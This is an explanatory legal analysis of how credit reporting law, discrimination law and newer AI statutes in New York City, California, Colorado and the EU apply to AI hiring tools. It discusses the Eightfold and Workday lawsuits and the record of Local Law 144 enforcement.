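The CFPB withdrew the data broker proposal after five months. In *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V); Withdrawal* (2025), published on May 15, the agency said that a rule was not "necessary or appropriate at this time". It said the proposal did not match its new policy goals or its current interpretation of the Act, which it was revising. It also cited comments that questioned whether the proposal fit the Act's text and whether the CFPB had the authority to issue it. Any future rule would require a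 new proposal. CDIA (2025) welcomed the decision and noted that it had raised these concerns in its letter.

The proposal never took effect and the circular was not binding, so no company's legal duties changed in those six months. But the regulator's view of which companies had duties did change, and that matters to a company deciding whether to build a system for handling disputes. A data broker that started building one in January 2025 would, by June, have had much less reason to finish it. This shift followed a change of administration, and another administration could reverse it by starting a new rulemaking. Congress did not amend either definition.

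The CFPB's change of position affected private plaintiffs less than the agency's own staff. Under *Loper Bright*, a court owes no more deference to the narrower interpretation the CFPB promised than to the broader one it dropped. A worker can still argue that a hiring score is a consumer report, as plaintiffs have done against the AI hiring company Eightfold, but can no longer cite the circular as the CFPB's current view.

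### State credit reporting laws

About half the states have credit reporting laws of their own. In May 2026, NCLC urged states to interpret the definitions in those laws, through rules or guidance, the way the CFPB's abandoned 2024 proposal would have interpreted the federal ones. State attorneys general could also sue data brokers that already fit the federal definition or a state one.

How far this can go depends on each state's wording. NCLC's survey lists eleven states, including New York, New Jersey and Colorado, whose definitions of both terms are the same as or similar to the federal ones. Other states' definitions are too narrow. Massachusetts, Georgia and Louisiana cover only credit information, and Ohio covers only information used for insurance. Washington excludes marketing lists, which were a main target of the CFPB's proposal. California has two separate statutes, one for credit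 information and one for character and mode of living.

Vermont's definition of a consumer report resembles the federal one but, according to NCLC, has no purpose requirement. If courts apply it that way, a broker that sells income data to advertisers in Vermont could be supplying consumer reports under state law, even without the reinterpretation the CFPB attempted.

Federal law may limit what states can do. In 2022 the CFPB interpreted the Act as generally allowing stricter state laws, but it later withdrew that interpretation in the same notice that withdrew the circular. NCLC disputes the CFPB's more recent guidance on state laws. It thinks the Act probably wouldn't stop a state from clarifying whom its own law covers, though it calls the federal provisions on state laws "messy and complicated".

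For states with no credit reporting law or a narrow one, NCLC recommends copying California's DELETE Act, which lets people ask all registered data brokers to delete their information with a single request. That law applies to businesses that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with, so nobody has to prove what the seller intended buyers to do with it. It exempts activities that the federal Act covers, so a broker that denies being a consumer reporting agency gives up the exemption. Deletion is a different remedy from correction. Someone who loses a job because of a false record needs to know which company supplied it, and a deletion request made afterward won't reveal that.

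## Is AI hiring software a consumer reporting agency? The Eightfold case

On January 20, 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, a company in Santa Clara, California, whose software ranks candidates for employers. They claim that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and ignores the duties that come with it. They don't claim that the software is biased. The case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, tests whether a definition that Congress wrote for credit bureaus covers AI hiring software.

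The applicants sued in a California state court. Eightfold moved the case to the federal court for Northern California and asked that court to dismiss it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on August 4, 2026, and had not ruled by September 1, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). On such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. If she lets the case continue, Eightfold could still disprove those claims later.

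### The product as the plaintiffs describe it

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik base most of their description of Eightfold on its marketing, privacy policy, patent and engineering blog. According to their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), Eightfold has more than 100 customers, including Microsoft, PayPal, Morgan Stanley and Starbucks. Applicants start on the employer's website but apply through pages at an eightfold.ai address. Kistler, who has about 19 years of product and project management experience, applied for two jobs at PayPal in December 2025. Bhaumik applied to Microsoft around July 2025 for a job managing responsible AI programs and received an automated rejection two days later. Neither got an interview for any job she applied for through Eightfold.

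The software produces a "Match Score" in three steps. A language model first compares the applicant's experience with the job description, so a machine learning engineer at a fintech company and a data scientist at an insurer can count as similar. The software then calculates narrower measures, such as how much the applicant's skills overlap with those required, whether the job fits their level of seniority, and how closely they resemble the hiring manager and successful employees in the same role. Finally, a model trained on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes combines these measures into a prediction. The score runs from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5, and employers can sort applicants by it. The plaintiffs allege that employers typically review only those ranked highly.

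The plaintiffs allege a procedural violation. Before supplying a report for hiring, a consumer reporting agency must have the employer certify that it has told the applicant about the report and obtained written permission, and that it will let the applicant see and dispute the report before a rejection. The plaintiffs say Eightfold never asked employers for this certification. They have to show that Eightfold meets the definition of a consumer reporting agency, but not that any score was wrong.

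### Assembling or evaluating

The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold assembles information when it gathers data on applicants and evaluates it when it turns the data into a score, either of which would be enough.

Eightfold argues that it only supplies software. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports the company's position that employers integrate the software into their own hiring systems and use it to analyze information that applicants provide. On this view, the employer does the evaluating. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind Judge Gonzalez Rogers, adopted a similar argument for Fannie Mae in *Zabriskie* but removed it from the amended opinion, so she has to decide the question without binding precedent on it.

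The alleged facts make Eightfold's platform look more like a service than a tool. FTC staff excused sellers of credit report software in 1997 on the assumption that the seller had no further connection to the information. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) describes Eightfold's platform as cloud-based, so employers do not buy a program and run it on their own computers. The plaintiffs also read Eightfold's privacy policy to mean that the company keeps an applicant's data and can use it later to evaluate the same person, or other people, for other jobs. If it does, it still has a connection to the information.

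Eightfold has a better argument based on how the score works. It describes the Match Score as "not a stand-alone score for a candidate" but a measure of fit with requirements that the employer sets when it calibrates the job. If the employer decides what counts and the software only applies those choices, the employer is arguably the evaluator. But the employer doesn't choose how much each measure matters. The model learned that from other companies' hiring, and this judgment is a large part of what Eightfold advertises.

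The information must also bear on one of the Act's seven characteristics. The plaintiffs quote the privacy policy, which lists inferences about applicants' "behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because California's privacy law uses nearly the same words to describe a category of data that companies must disclose, and many privacy policies copy that wording. But the plaintiffs hardly need the quotation, because FTC staff count education and professional licenses as covered information, and a Match Score depends on such facts.

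### Where the data comes from

The main factual dispute is whether Eightfold uses information from outside the application, as the plaintiffs allege. They quote marketing that describes "analyzing data" from career sites, job boards and résumé databases such as LinkedIn and GitHub. They also quote a privacy policy under which Eightfold takes professional data from such sites to build candidate profiles. They further allege that Eightfold collects applicants' social media profiles, location data and records of their internet and device activity.

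Eightfold denies it, saying its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers". In July 2026 it told the court that it does not compile dossiers on applicants from third-party sources, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

Both sides could be partly right, because "outside data" can mean two things. Eightfold might look up an applicant on LinkedIn or GitHub and add what it finds to their profile. Or it might use outside data about millions of other people to train the model, then score each applicant from the application alone. Most of the marketing the plaintiffs quote, such as the "1.5 billion global data points", is about training data. The three steps in the engineering blog would work without looking anyone up. The privacy policy is better evidence of lookups, but it only describes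 what Eightfold may do and doesn't show that it looked up any particular applicant. The plaintiffs make their claims about their own data "upon information and belief", meaning they believe them without having direct proof.

Eightfold's denial is also ambiguous. An applicant who pastes in a link to a LinkedIn profile has intentionally shared it but may not expect anyone to analyze the whole page. Data "provided by our customers" could include an employer's notes on an application the same person made three years earlier.

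The definition covers anyone who assembles or evaluates "information on consumers" for the required purpose, and it places no limit on where that information comes from. A résumé is information on a consumer, so the definition, read literally, would cover a vendor that scores only résumés. Under that reading, the plaintiffs could win without proving that Eightfold searched for information beyond what applicants submitted.

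Lawyers nonetheless expect the source of the data to matter. The law firm ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) suggests that a court could treat the platform as an internal scoring tool if its inputs come largely from the employer. If they come largely from applicants, a court could conclude that applicants control the algorithm's inputs. This second point answers the objection to secret dossiers, since information that applicants supply themselves is not secret to them. It is a weaker answer to the objection to scores, because an applicant who writes every word of a résumé still has no say in how the model scores a two-year gap in it.

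The plaintiffs have a fallback argument in the CFPB's Circular 2024-06, now withdrawn, which said that a company could be assembling information if it collected people's data to train an algorithm that scores workers. The text of the Act allows this reading, because the training data is information on consumers and the company gathers it to produce reports, even though each report is about somebody else. The reading would be very broad, since almost every hiring model learns from data about people, but it would not cover every developer. A company that trains a general-purpose language model on text from the web isn't gathering that text to supply hiring reports, so the purpose requirement would exclude the company.

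If the judge decides that the Act applies only when a vendor uses outside data about the applicant, vendors can easily avoid it by no longer looking people up. That would improve applicants' privacy, but they would have no right under the Act to see or dispute a score that the vendor computed from their résumés alone.

### Purpose, and who receives the report

Purpose is the hardest part of the definition for Eightfold to contest, though Thomson Reuters and Fannie Mae both won on it. Thomson Reuters forbade customers to use its product for hiring, but Eightfold can't, because its customers buy the product for hiring. Unlike Fannie Mae, Eightfold also has no transaction of its own to cite as the purpose.

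Eightfold argues that its purpose is to provide software, not to sell reports. Customers do pay for access to a platform, and no one buys a separate report on Kistler. But the definition doesn't require a company to sell reports individually, and a score on a recruiter's screen seems to qualify as a report if it comes from someone other than the recruiter's employer.

Eightfold argues that employers use its software for their own decisions about their own applicants, which would put them in the same position as a bank that scores its own borrowers. The plaintiffs answer that PayPal and Microsoft are separate companies that receive an assessment from Eightfold. The definition has no exception for information that the recipient uses internally, and lenders also use credit reports internally.

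The argument would be stronger if Eightfold kept each employer's data separate and learned nothing from it. The plaintiffs allege the opposite, quoting an Eightfold advertisement for a platform that learns from "every talent decision". If the platform carries what it learns about an individual applicant from one employer to the next, it resembles the town retailers who pooled what they knew about their customers. The resemblance is much weaker if only general patterns pass between employers. The judge can't tell from the filings which is true.

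The Act's exclusion for recruiters who interview a candidate's former colleagues supports the plaintiffs, because Congress would have had little reason to write it if the definition didn't already cover firms that assess candidates for employers. But the exclusion concerns firms that question other people about a candidate, so it is weak evidence that the definition covers a vendor that reads only what the candidate wrote.

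### The exclusion for a company's own dealings

Another possible defense is the exclusion for information "solely as to transactions or experiences" between the consumer and whoever makes the report. An analysis in National Law Review suggests that the court might consider whether AI hiring tools fall within this exclusion, and Epstein Becker Green lists it among the threshold questions in the case.

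Eightfold would have to argue that an application typed into its web pages is a transaction between the applicant and Eightfold. That reading is strained because the applicant is dealing with PayPal and may never have heard of Eightfold. Even if a court accepted it, the word "solely" would be a problem, because the score also reflects the employer's requirements, the profiles of successful employees and the outcomes of other people's applications, none of which are dealings with the applicant.

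The employer has a better claim to the exclusion because it received the application. But if the employer makes the report, it is reporting to itself, and the case again depends on whether Eightfold is a separate party or part of the employer's own process.

### What a ruling for the applicants would give them

*Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool* (Kulp, 2026) compares the plaintiffs' theory to the rules that make credit agencies explain what lowered someone's score. A job applicant's rights would be somewhat different. An applicant who asked Eightfold for their file could see the data in it but perhaps not the Match Score, which is arguably one of the "risk scores or predictors" that agencies may withhold. A separate rule requiring disclosure of credit scores covers only scores that lenders use to predict credit behavior. The applicant would be more likely to see the Match Score in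 the copy of the report that the employer must give them before rejecting them.

This would change how employers use such software. A company that ranks 2,000 applicants and rejects 1,900 because of their scores would have to get permission from all 2,000 beforehand, send each of the 1,900 a copy of their report, and wait before making the rejections final. Bhaumik's rejection after two days would probably have come too soon.

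The Act's duty of accuracy is harder to apply. A bureau can check whether an eviction lawsuit was against Dana Ortiz, but no record can confirm or refute a prediction that somebody is a 2.5 out of 5 for a job. An applicant could usefully dispute the inputs, such as a degree the software failed to read, but the employer might fill the job before the vendor finished a 30-day investigation.

Even if the court finds that the Act covers Eightfold, the plaintiffs could collect little. The Act's fixed payments require a willful violation, and companies have avoided them by showing that their reading of the Act was reasonable, even if wrong. No appeals court has ruled on a product like Eightfold's. The plaintiffs cite the CFPB circular as a warning that Eightfold ignored, but every application they give a date for came after the CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025. If they prove willfulness, the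 total will depend on the size of the class. An analysis in the National Law Review mentions Eightfold's database of a billion profiles in this context, but the class includes only US residents who applied for jobs and were scored.

The plaintiffs make a second claim under a California statute on investigative reports, which they quote as providing $10,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater. Their quotation omits the statute's exception for class actions, in which the $10,000 alternative is unavailable.

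Federal courts also require a concrete injury, which is probably why the plaintiffs describe the missing certifications as an invasion of privacy. If Judge Gonzalez Rogers found no such injury, the case would return to the state court where it began, and Eightfold's arguments about the definition would be left to a judge there.

### Workday and the agent theory

Another lawsuit in the same federal court challenges a hiring software company under discrimination law. In February 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose human resources software has more than 11,500 customers. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Federal discrimination laws apply mostly to employers, and Workday was not the employer for the jobs Mobley wanted.

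Those laws, however, define an employer to include its agents. Mobley argues that when a company lets Workday's tools decide which applicants move forward, it hands Workday part of the employer's job, and the duty not to discriminate goes with it. This theory covers a vendor because of its role, regardless of where it got its data, whether its output counts as a report or what it intended the customer to do.

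On July 12, 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's claim against Workday to proceed (Karasik, Maatman and Schaller, *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*). She rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it found workers for employers. Software that only applies an employer's fixed rules, such as rejecting anyone without a nursing license, would probably not make its supplier an agent. Epstein Becker Green distinguishes such software from tools that score, rank or filter applicants.

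In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age claims proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide who are 40 or older. She found that Mobley had adequately alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the standard for letting claims proceed on behalf of a group at this stage is low.

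Workday then argued that the age discrimination law lets employees, but not applicants, sue over practices that harm older people without intent to discriminate. Judge Lin rejected this on March 6, 2026, but dismissed some California-law claims and one plaintiff's disability claim. Bussing concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the order had changed little. The plaintiffs amended their complaint, and on June 22 Judge Lin let most of the revised claims go ahead. The revised disability claim survived on the theory that the tools penalize gaps in employment, which can result from medical leave.

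The June ruling also extended the case's geographic reach, so California's discrimination law may protect people who applied for jobs in other states. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Judge Lin found a sufficient link to California in the allegation that Workday designs, develops and operates its tools there. If higher courts agree, a vendor based in California could not avoid the state's law by arguing that its customers or their applicants are elsewhere.

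Eightfold's defense in *Kistler* could expose a software vendor to the kind of claim made in *Mobley*. Eightfold says that the Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't cover its software because the software is part of the employer's internal process. But the more closely a vendor's scoring belongs to that process, the more the vendor looks like the employer's agent, which is the basis for the discrimination claims in *Mobley*. A vendor can try to avoid both the Act and discrimination law by saying that it supplies a passive tool and that the employer makes every decision, but that is hard to reconcile with advertising that promises to find the best candidates.

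The two laws also require plaintiffs to prove different things. Kistler and Bhaumik have to show that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency and skipped the required steps. They don't need evidence about how it treats any group. Mobley has to show that Workday's tools disadvantage a protected group, and Workday holds most of the evidence. A magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that Workday may be able to withhold bias tests it ran at its lawyers' direction, but not the underlying facts about how its tools perform. If *Kistler* survives, the plaintiffs could also demand records that settle whether Eightfold looks applicants up. In *Mobley*, the parties were still exchanging evidence more than three years after the lawsuit began, and no court had decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

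## AI laws that cover companies by what their systems are used for

Newer rules in New York City, California, Colorado and the European Union apply directly to automated decisions about jobs, unlike the credit reporting law that Kistler and Bhaumik rely on. Lawmakers still had to separate software that shapes a decision from software that is only used along the way, and the four laws do this differently.

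### A list of decisions and a test of influence

Function-based AI laws usually define their scope with a list of decisions or sectors, such as hiring, lending and housing, and an influence test, which sets how much a system must contribute to a listed decision before the law applies. The Fair Credit Reporting Act has a simple version of both, with a short list of eligibility decisions and a requirement that the information be "a factor" in them.

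Lawmakers need some test of how much a system influences a decision, because nearly every decision now involves software. A recruiter may open résumés in a PDF reader, sort them into folders and spell-check the rejection letters. A law that covered every program used in hiring would cover the PDF reader, the file manager and the spell-checker.

New York City's Local Law 144 has the shortest list, covering only the screening of people for jobs and promotions. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions cover financial services, housing, education, work and health care. Colorado's SB 26-189 adds insurance and essential government services. However, it covers only work that could create an "employer-employee relationship", while California includes independent contracting. A delivery company that uses software to choose contractors could therefore be covered in California but not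 in Colorado. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists specific uses in eight areas, including employment, policing, border control and the courts. The European Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new act of Parliament.

Some harmful scoring isn't on any of the lists. A California judge ruled that the Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't cover The Retail Equation's scores for suspicious shop returns. Those scores don't seem to fit any of the four either, and Colorado also excludes fraud prevention.

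New York City's definition also has a technological part. In its *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, splits the definition into technology, employment decision and influence. The technology condition requires a computer to at least partly choose the inputs or how much each one counts, to improve the accuracy of its predictions. An employer that ranks applicants with a points formula written by its own staff is not covered, even if the formula has the same effect as a trained model. The EU Act likewise applies only to AI systems. The Colorado and California definitions require only technology that processes personal data and "uses computation".

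### How much influence is enough

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the rule issued by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, a tool does this if an employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment. A tool whose output counts for a third of the decision is outside the law if something else counts for more. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier research that found industry lobbying had influenced the definition.

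California's test is narrower. Its regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisionmaking, meaning a business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, must analyze it with other relevant information, and must have authority to change the decision. An earlier draft would also have covered tools whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but the state's privacy agency dropped that wording.

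The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" a decision. The technology's output must be a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. "Incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" don't count. The attorney general may write rules to clarify what "materially influences" means.

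The EU Act starts from the opposite presumption. A system intended for a use on the Annex III list is high-risk unless it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Article 6(3) grants the exception to systems that meet at least one of four conditions:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
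- It looks for patterns in past decisions and isn't meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment on the list.

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, such as by predicting how well they will perform at work.

Material influence brings a system under Colorado's law, while in Europe a system can be exempt for lacking it. When the facts are unclear, the Colorado attorney general would have to show that a tool had material influence, while a European developer would have to show that its tool did not.

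Of these tests, only New York City's has had much real use so far. California's requirements for automated decisions and Colorado's law apply from January 1, 2027. The EU's duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to move the date to December 2, 2027.

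### One ranking tool under four laws

Suppose a company with offices in New York, Los Angeles, Denver and Dublin gets 400 applications in each city for an accounting job. It licenses software that uses a trained model to score and rank applicants by predicted job performance. In each city, a recruiter who understands the scores reads all 400 applications and picks 20 people to interview. Company policy gives experience 40 percent of the weight, the software's score 35 percent and the cover letter 25 percent.

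Local Law 144 doesn't cover the tool in New York, because experience counts for more than the score and the recruiter can disregard the ranking. If the company swapped the two weights, the law would apply, even though the software and the applicants were the same. The employer would then need an independent bias audit no more than a year old, a public summary of the results, and a notice to city residents at least ten business days before using the tool. The law would still apply if a person made the final choice later. DCWP says, for example, that an employer needs an audit even if it uses a tool only to screen résumés and schedule interviews.

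California's regulations don't cover the tool under either set of weights, as long as the recruiter actually analyzes the applications and can depart from the ranking. Morrison Foerster notes that if the regulations did apply, people could learn about the tool and opt out before any decision, whereas Colorado's rights mostly arise after a bad result.

Colorado's law covers the tool. A score worth 35 percent is hard to call trivial, and the statute lists ranking as one way an output can affect a decision. Using a recruiter doesn't exempt the company. The company could argue that the recruiter would have picked the same 20 people without the software, but it would need evidence, such as choices made before anyone saw the scores. Otherwise it must tell applicants about the tool beforehand and, within 30 days of a rejection, explain the tool's role. An applicant can then ask to correct wrong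 personal data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", have a trained person reconsider the decision without defaulting to the software's output. An applicant could correct a misread degree, but the law doesn't require anyone to correct a score or a prediction.

In Dublin, the tool is high-risk because Annex III includes systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The developer cannot use the exception for preparatory work, even if the ranking only helps the recruiter prepare, because the software profiles applicants. The weights in the employer's policy make no difference. The developer has most of the duties, such as managing risks and documenting how the system works.

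Now suppose the recruiter is short of time and opens only the top 50 applications. The ranking alone has eliminated the other 350 people. Under New York's rule, the company is relying solely on the output for those applicants. It could argue that the ranking only set the reading order, but that is hard to defend for applications nobody read. Under California's rule, no human was involved in the 350 rejections. A recruiter's lack of time can therefore bring the tool under both laws, and nobody outside the company would know.

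| Law | Influence needed | Recruiter reads all 400 applications, score counts for 35 percent | Recruiter opens only the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Output is the only factor, the heaviest one, or overrules others | Not covered | Probably covered |
| California regulations | Decision made without human involvement | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | More than a trivial factor, and affects the outcome | Covered | Covered |
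| EU AI Act | Presumed for listed uses, with exceptions that profiling systems can't use | Covered | Covered |

### Compliance in New York City

Local Law 144 is the only one of the four with an enforcement record. DCWP began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. That autumn, 155 Cornell students looked for its effects at 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer, searching the company's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a job seeker would. The employers were a random sample from a list of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or were leading providers of internships.

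The students and researchers found bias audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted audits. The study covered professional employers in the first months of a new law. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

When the researchers emailed employers to check for anything they had missed, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. One employer posted an audit along with a long disclaimer explaining why the law didn't cover its tool.

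Wright and colleagues could not conclude that the other employers had violated the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided, correctly or not, that the tool's score doesn't carry enough weight for the law to apply. It might not know about the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have emailed its notices, or put the audit on a page the students didn't find. It might also have commissioned an audit and chosen not to publish it. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where nobody outside the company can tell whether it is violating the law or exempt from it.

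Under the influence test, whether the law covers a tool depends on how much weight the employer gives its output, which only the employer knows. An employer that decides its tool is outside the law doesn't have to tell anyone or record its reasons. Wright and colleagues point out that an applicant could encounter the same vendor's tool at two companies but be able to consult an audit at only one. Without knowing how many employers the law covers, nobody can calculate what share of them obey it.

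Publishing an audit also carries a legal risk. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, and federal enforcement agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, but a low ratio on an employer's website could help someone who sues under other laws. The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 per violation for each day after that. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. In separate interviews, auditors said that many tools on the market fell below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This is consistent with employers choosing to publish good results, but the researchers couldn't rule out that employers with better tools were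 more likely to comply.

Later searches found more audits but did not establish how many employers comply. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 audits by early November 2024, covering about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may do nothing that Local Law 144 covers, so the true rate of compliance could still be anywhere from very low to fairly high. DCWP keeps no public collection of audits, and the researchers saw employers replace old audits with new ones at the same web address.

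### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP mostly waited for complaints, and the auditors phoned the city's 311 hotline to test whether complaints could reach the agency. The city misrouted 75 percent of the test calls. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

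DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditors' independence, the data they used and how the employers posted the results. Nobody has adjudicated these, but a difference this large suggests that DCWP's reviewers checked little beyond whether an audit existed.

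All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The Comptroller's comparison therefore shows how badly DCWP checked companies that had published an audit, but it does not estimate how many other companies should have published one.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it had received too few complaints to have seen much evidence either way. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

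Sources disagree about whether the law would allow more enforcement. Wright and colleagues wrote that it gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells bias audits, report the Comptroller's view that proactive enforcement is permitted but rare. Enforcement could improve under new leadership. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) says the current commissioner, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the FTC, has more money and staff and a new research division. It lists algorithmic decisions among his early priorities.

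More investigators would help only if they could find the employers that have decided the law doesn't cover them. Lawmakers could instead require companies to declare that decision. Similarly, the EU Act requires a developer that thinks its Annex III system qualifies for an exception to document its reasons before selling the system and to enter it in a public database. A regulator could then review the claimed exemptions, and an Annex III system on the market that wasn't in the database would be suspicious.

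Colorado has no equivalent. It requires a "deployer", defined as a company that deploys a covered tool, to keep records for three years. A company that concludes its tool doesn't materially influence anything is not a deployer, so it doesn't have to keep the evidence for that conclusion.

### Colorado replaces its law before using it

Colorado's legislature passed the country's first broad AI statute, SB 24-205, in 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems that made consequential decisions or were a "substantial factor" in making them. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers also had to run risk management programs and assess each system's effects. When Governor Jared Polis signed the law, he complained of a "complex compliance regime" and asked for changes (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

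The act was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, but legislators failed to agree on amendments and postponed it to June 30. Attempts to amend the act spanned two years and three legislative sessions, according to Ballard Spahr's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Meanwhile, President Trump attacked the act as "excessive State regulation" in a December 2025 executive order and told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

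In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court to block the act as unconstitutional, and the Justice Department intervened on its side. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act, or any law that replaced it that session, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, and the judge made the agreement an order. The legislature passed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14. The 2024 act never took effect. xAI signaled that it would ask the judge to block the new law too, so as of that May the new law's start date of January 1, 2027 depended partly on the court.

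The new law drops the duty of care and the risk assessments and leaves mostly notices, explanations and rights to correction and review. It also removes legal services from the list of covered decisions and refers to "automated decision-making technology" instead of AI. An output must now actually affect the outcome, whereas under the 2024 wording a substantial factor had to be "capable of altering" it.

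That change makes the law easier to justify but harder to enforce. A company can test in advance whether a score is capable of changing a decision by running the process with and without it. But whether a score did change the decision about a particular applicant depends on what the recruiter was thinking at the time. The statute expressly allows presumptions, so the attorney general could solve much of this problem with a rule presuming that a ranking influenced the decision if the recruiter saw it before choosing.

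Colorado's attorney general will need such shortcuts because only he can enforce the law. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for his department in 2026–27, assuming that the work would take two-fifths of one full-time job. He must generally give a company 60 days to correct a fixable violation. Rejected applicants can't sue under the law, so private cases won't shape it as they have shaped the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

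Companies in Colorado are also subject to older rules under the state's privacy act, which sort automated decisions into three grades by how much people are involved. A loan applicant, for instance, can opt out if the processing is solely automated or only reviewed by a human, but the lender may refuse the request if a human is more fully involved. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that SB 26-189 doesn't specify how the two laws interact. A lender could satisfy the privacy rules by giving its loan officer a real role and still have to provide every notice the newer law requires.

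### The case for regulating uses

The main argument for covering companies by use is that the harm an AI system can do depends on what it is used for. One language model can rank accountants for a job, summarize a recipe and suggest a name for a dog. Only the ranking can keep someone from getting a job, and a rule that applied to the model itself would burden the other two uses without protecting anyone. The company using the model also knows things its developer doesn't, such as which job it is filling and what happens to low-ranked applicants.

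A definition based on use can also last longer, as the Fair Credit Reporting Act's has. Colorado's new definition should last too, since it doesn't depend on whether the score comes from a language model or a statistical method invented in the 1950s.

The statute's exclusions will probably become outdated sooner. It exempts 14 kinds of technology by name, including calculators, firewalls and web caching. It exempts spreadsheets only if they require human analysis and don't use machine learning, a condition that spreadsheet programs with built-in AI may already fail. New York City's law has the opposite weakness, because its coverage depends on machine learning and an employer can avoid it by having staff set the weights by hand.

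The credit reporting definition has lasted, but it has needed constant reinterpretation. A use-based AI law with the same flexibility would need someone to bring cases over what it covers.

### Who defines the use

Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, objected to this approach in 2014, when advisers to President Obama wanted privacy law to focus more on how companies used data and less on what they collected. He argued that it lets companies define their own use of the data. A company describes what it does in the terms that suit it, and a regulator who disagrees has to find out what happens inside the company.

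New York City's experience supports Hoofnagle's argument. Employers decided for themselves how heavily their tools counted, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers had concluded that the law did not apply to them. Some of them were surely right, but an employer with a covered tool could give the same answer at no risk, just as data sellers have used disclaimers to keep their products outside the credit reporting law.

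The objection is strongest against the influence test. Ranking job applicants is plainly part of hiring, so companies argue about how much the ranking counted. Lawmakers can limit that argument by setting a low threshold, as the Fair Credit Reporting Act does with "a factor" and Colorado does with "non-de minimis", or rule the argument out for some systems, as the EU does for profiling. A low threshold will catch some trivial uses, which is why Colorado has a long list of exclusions.

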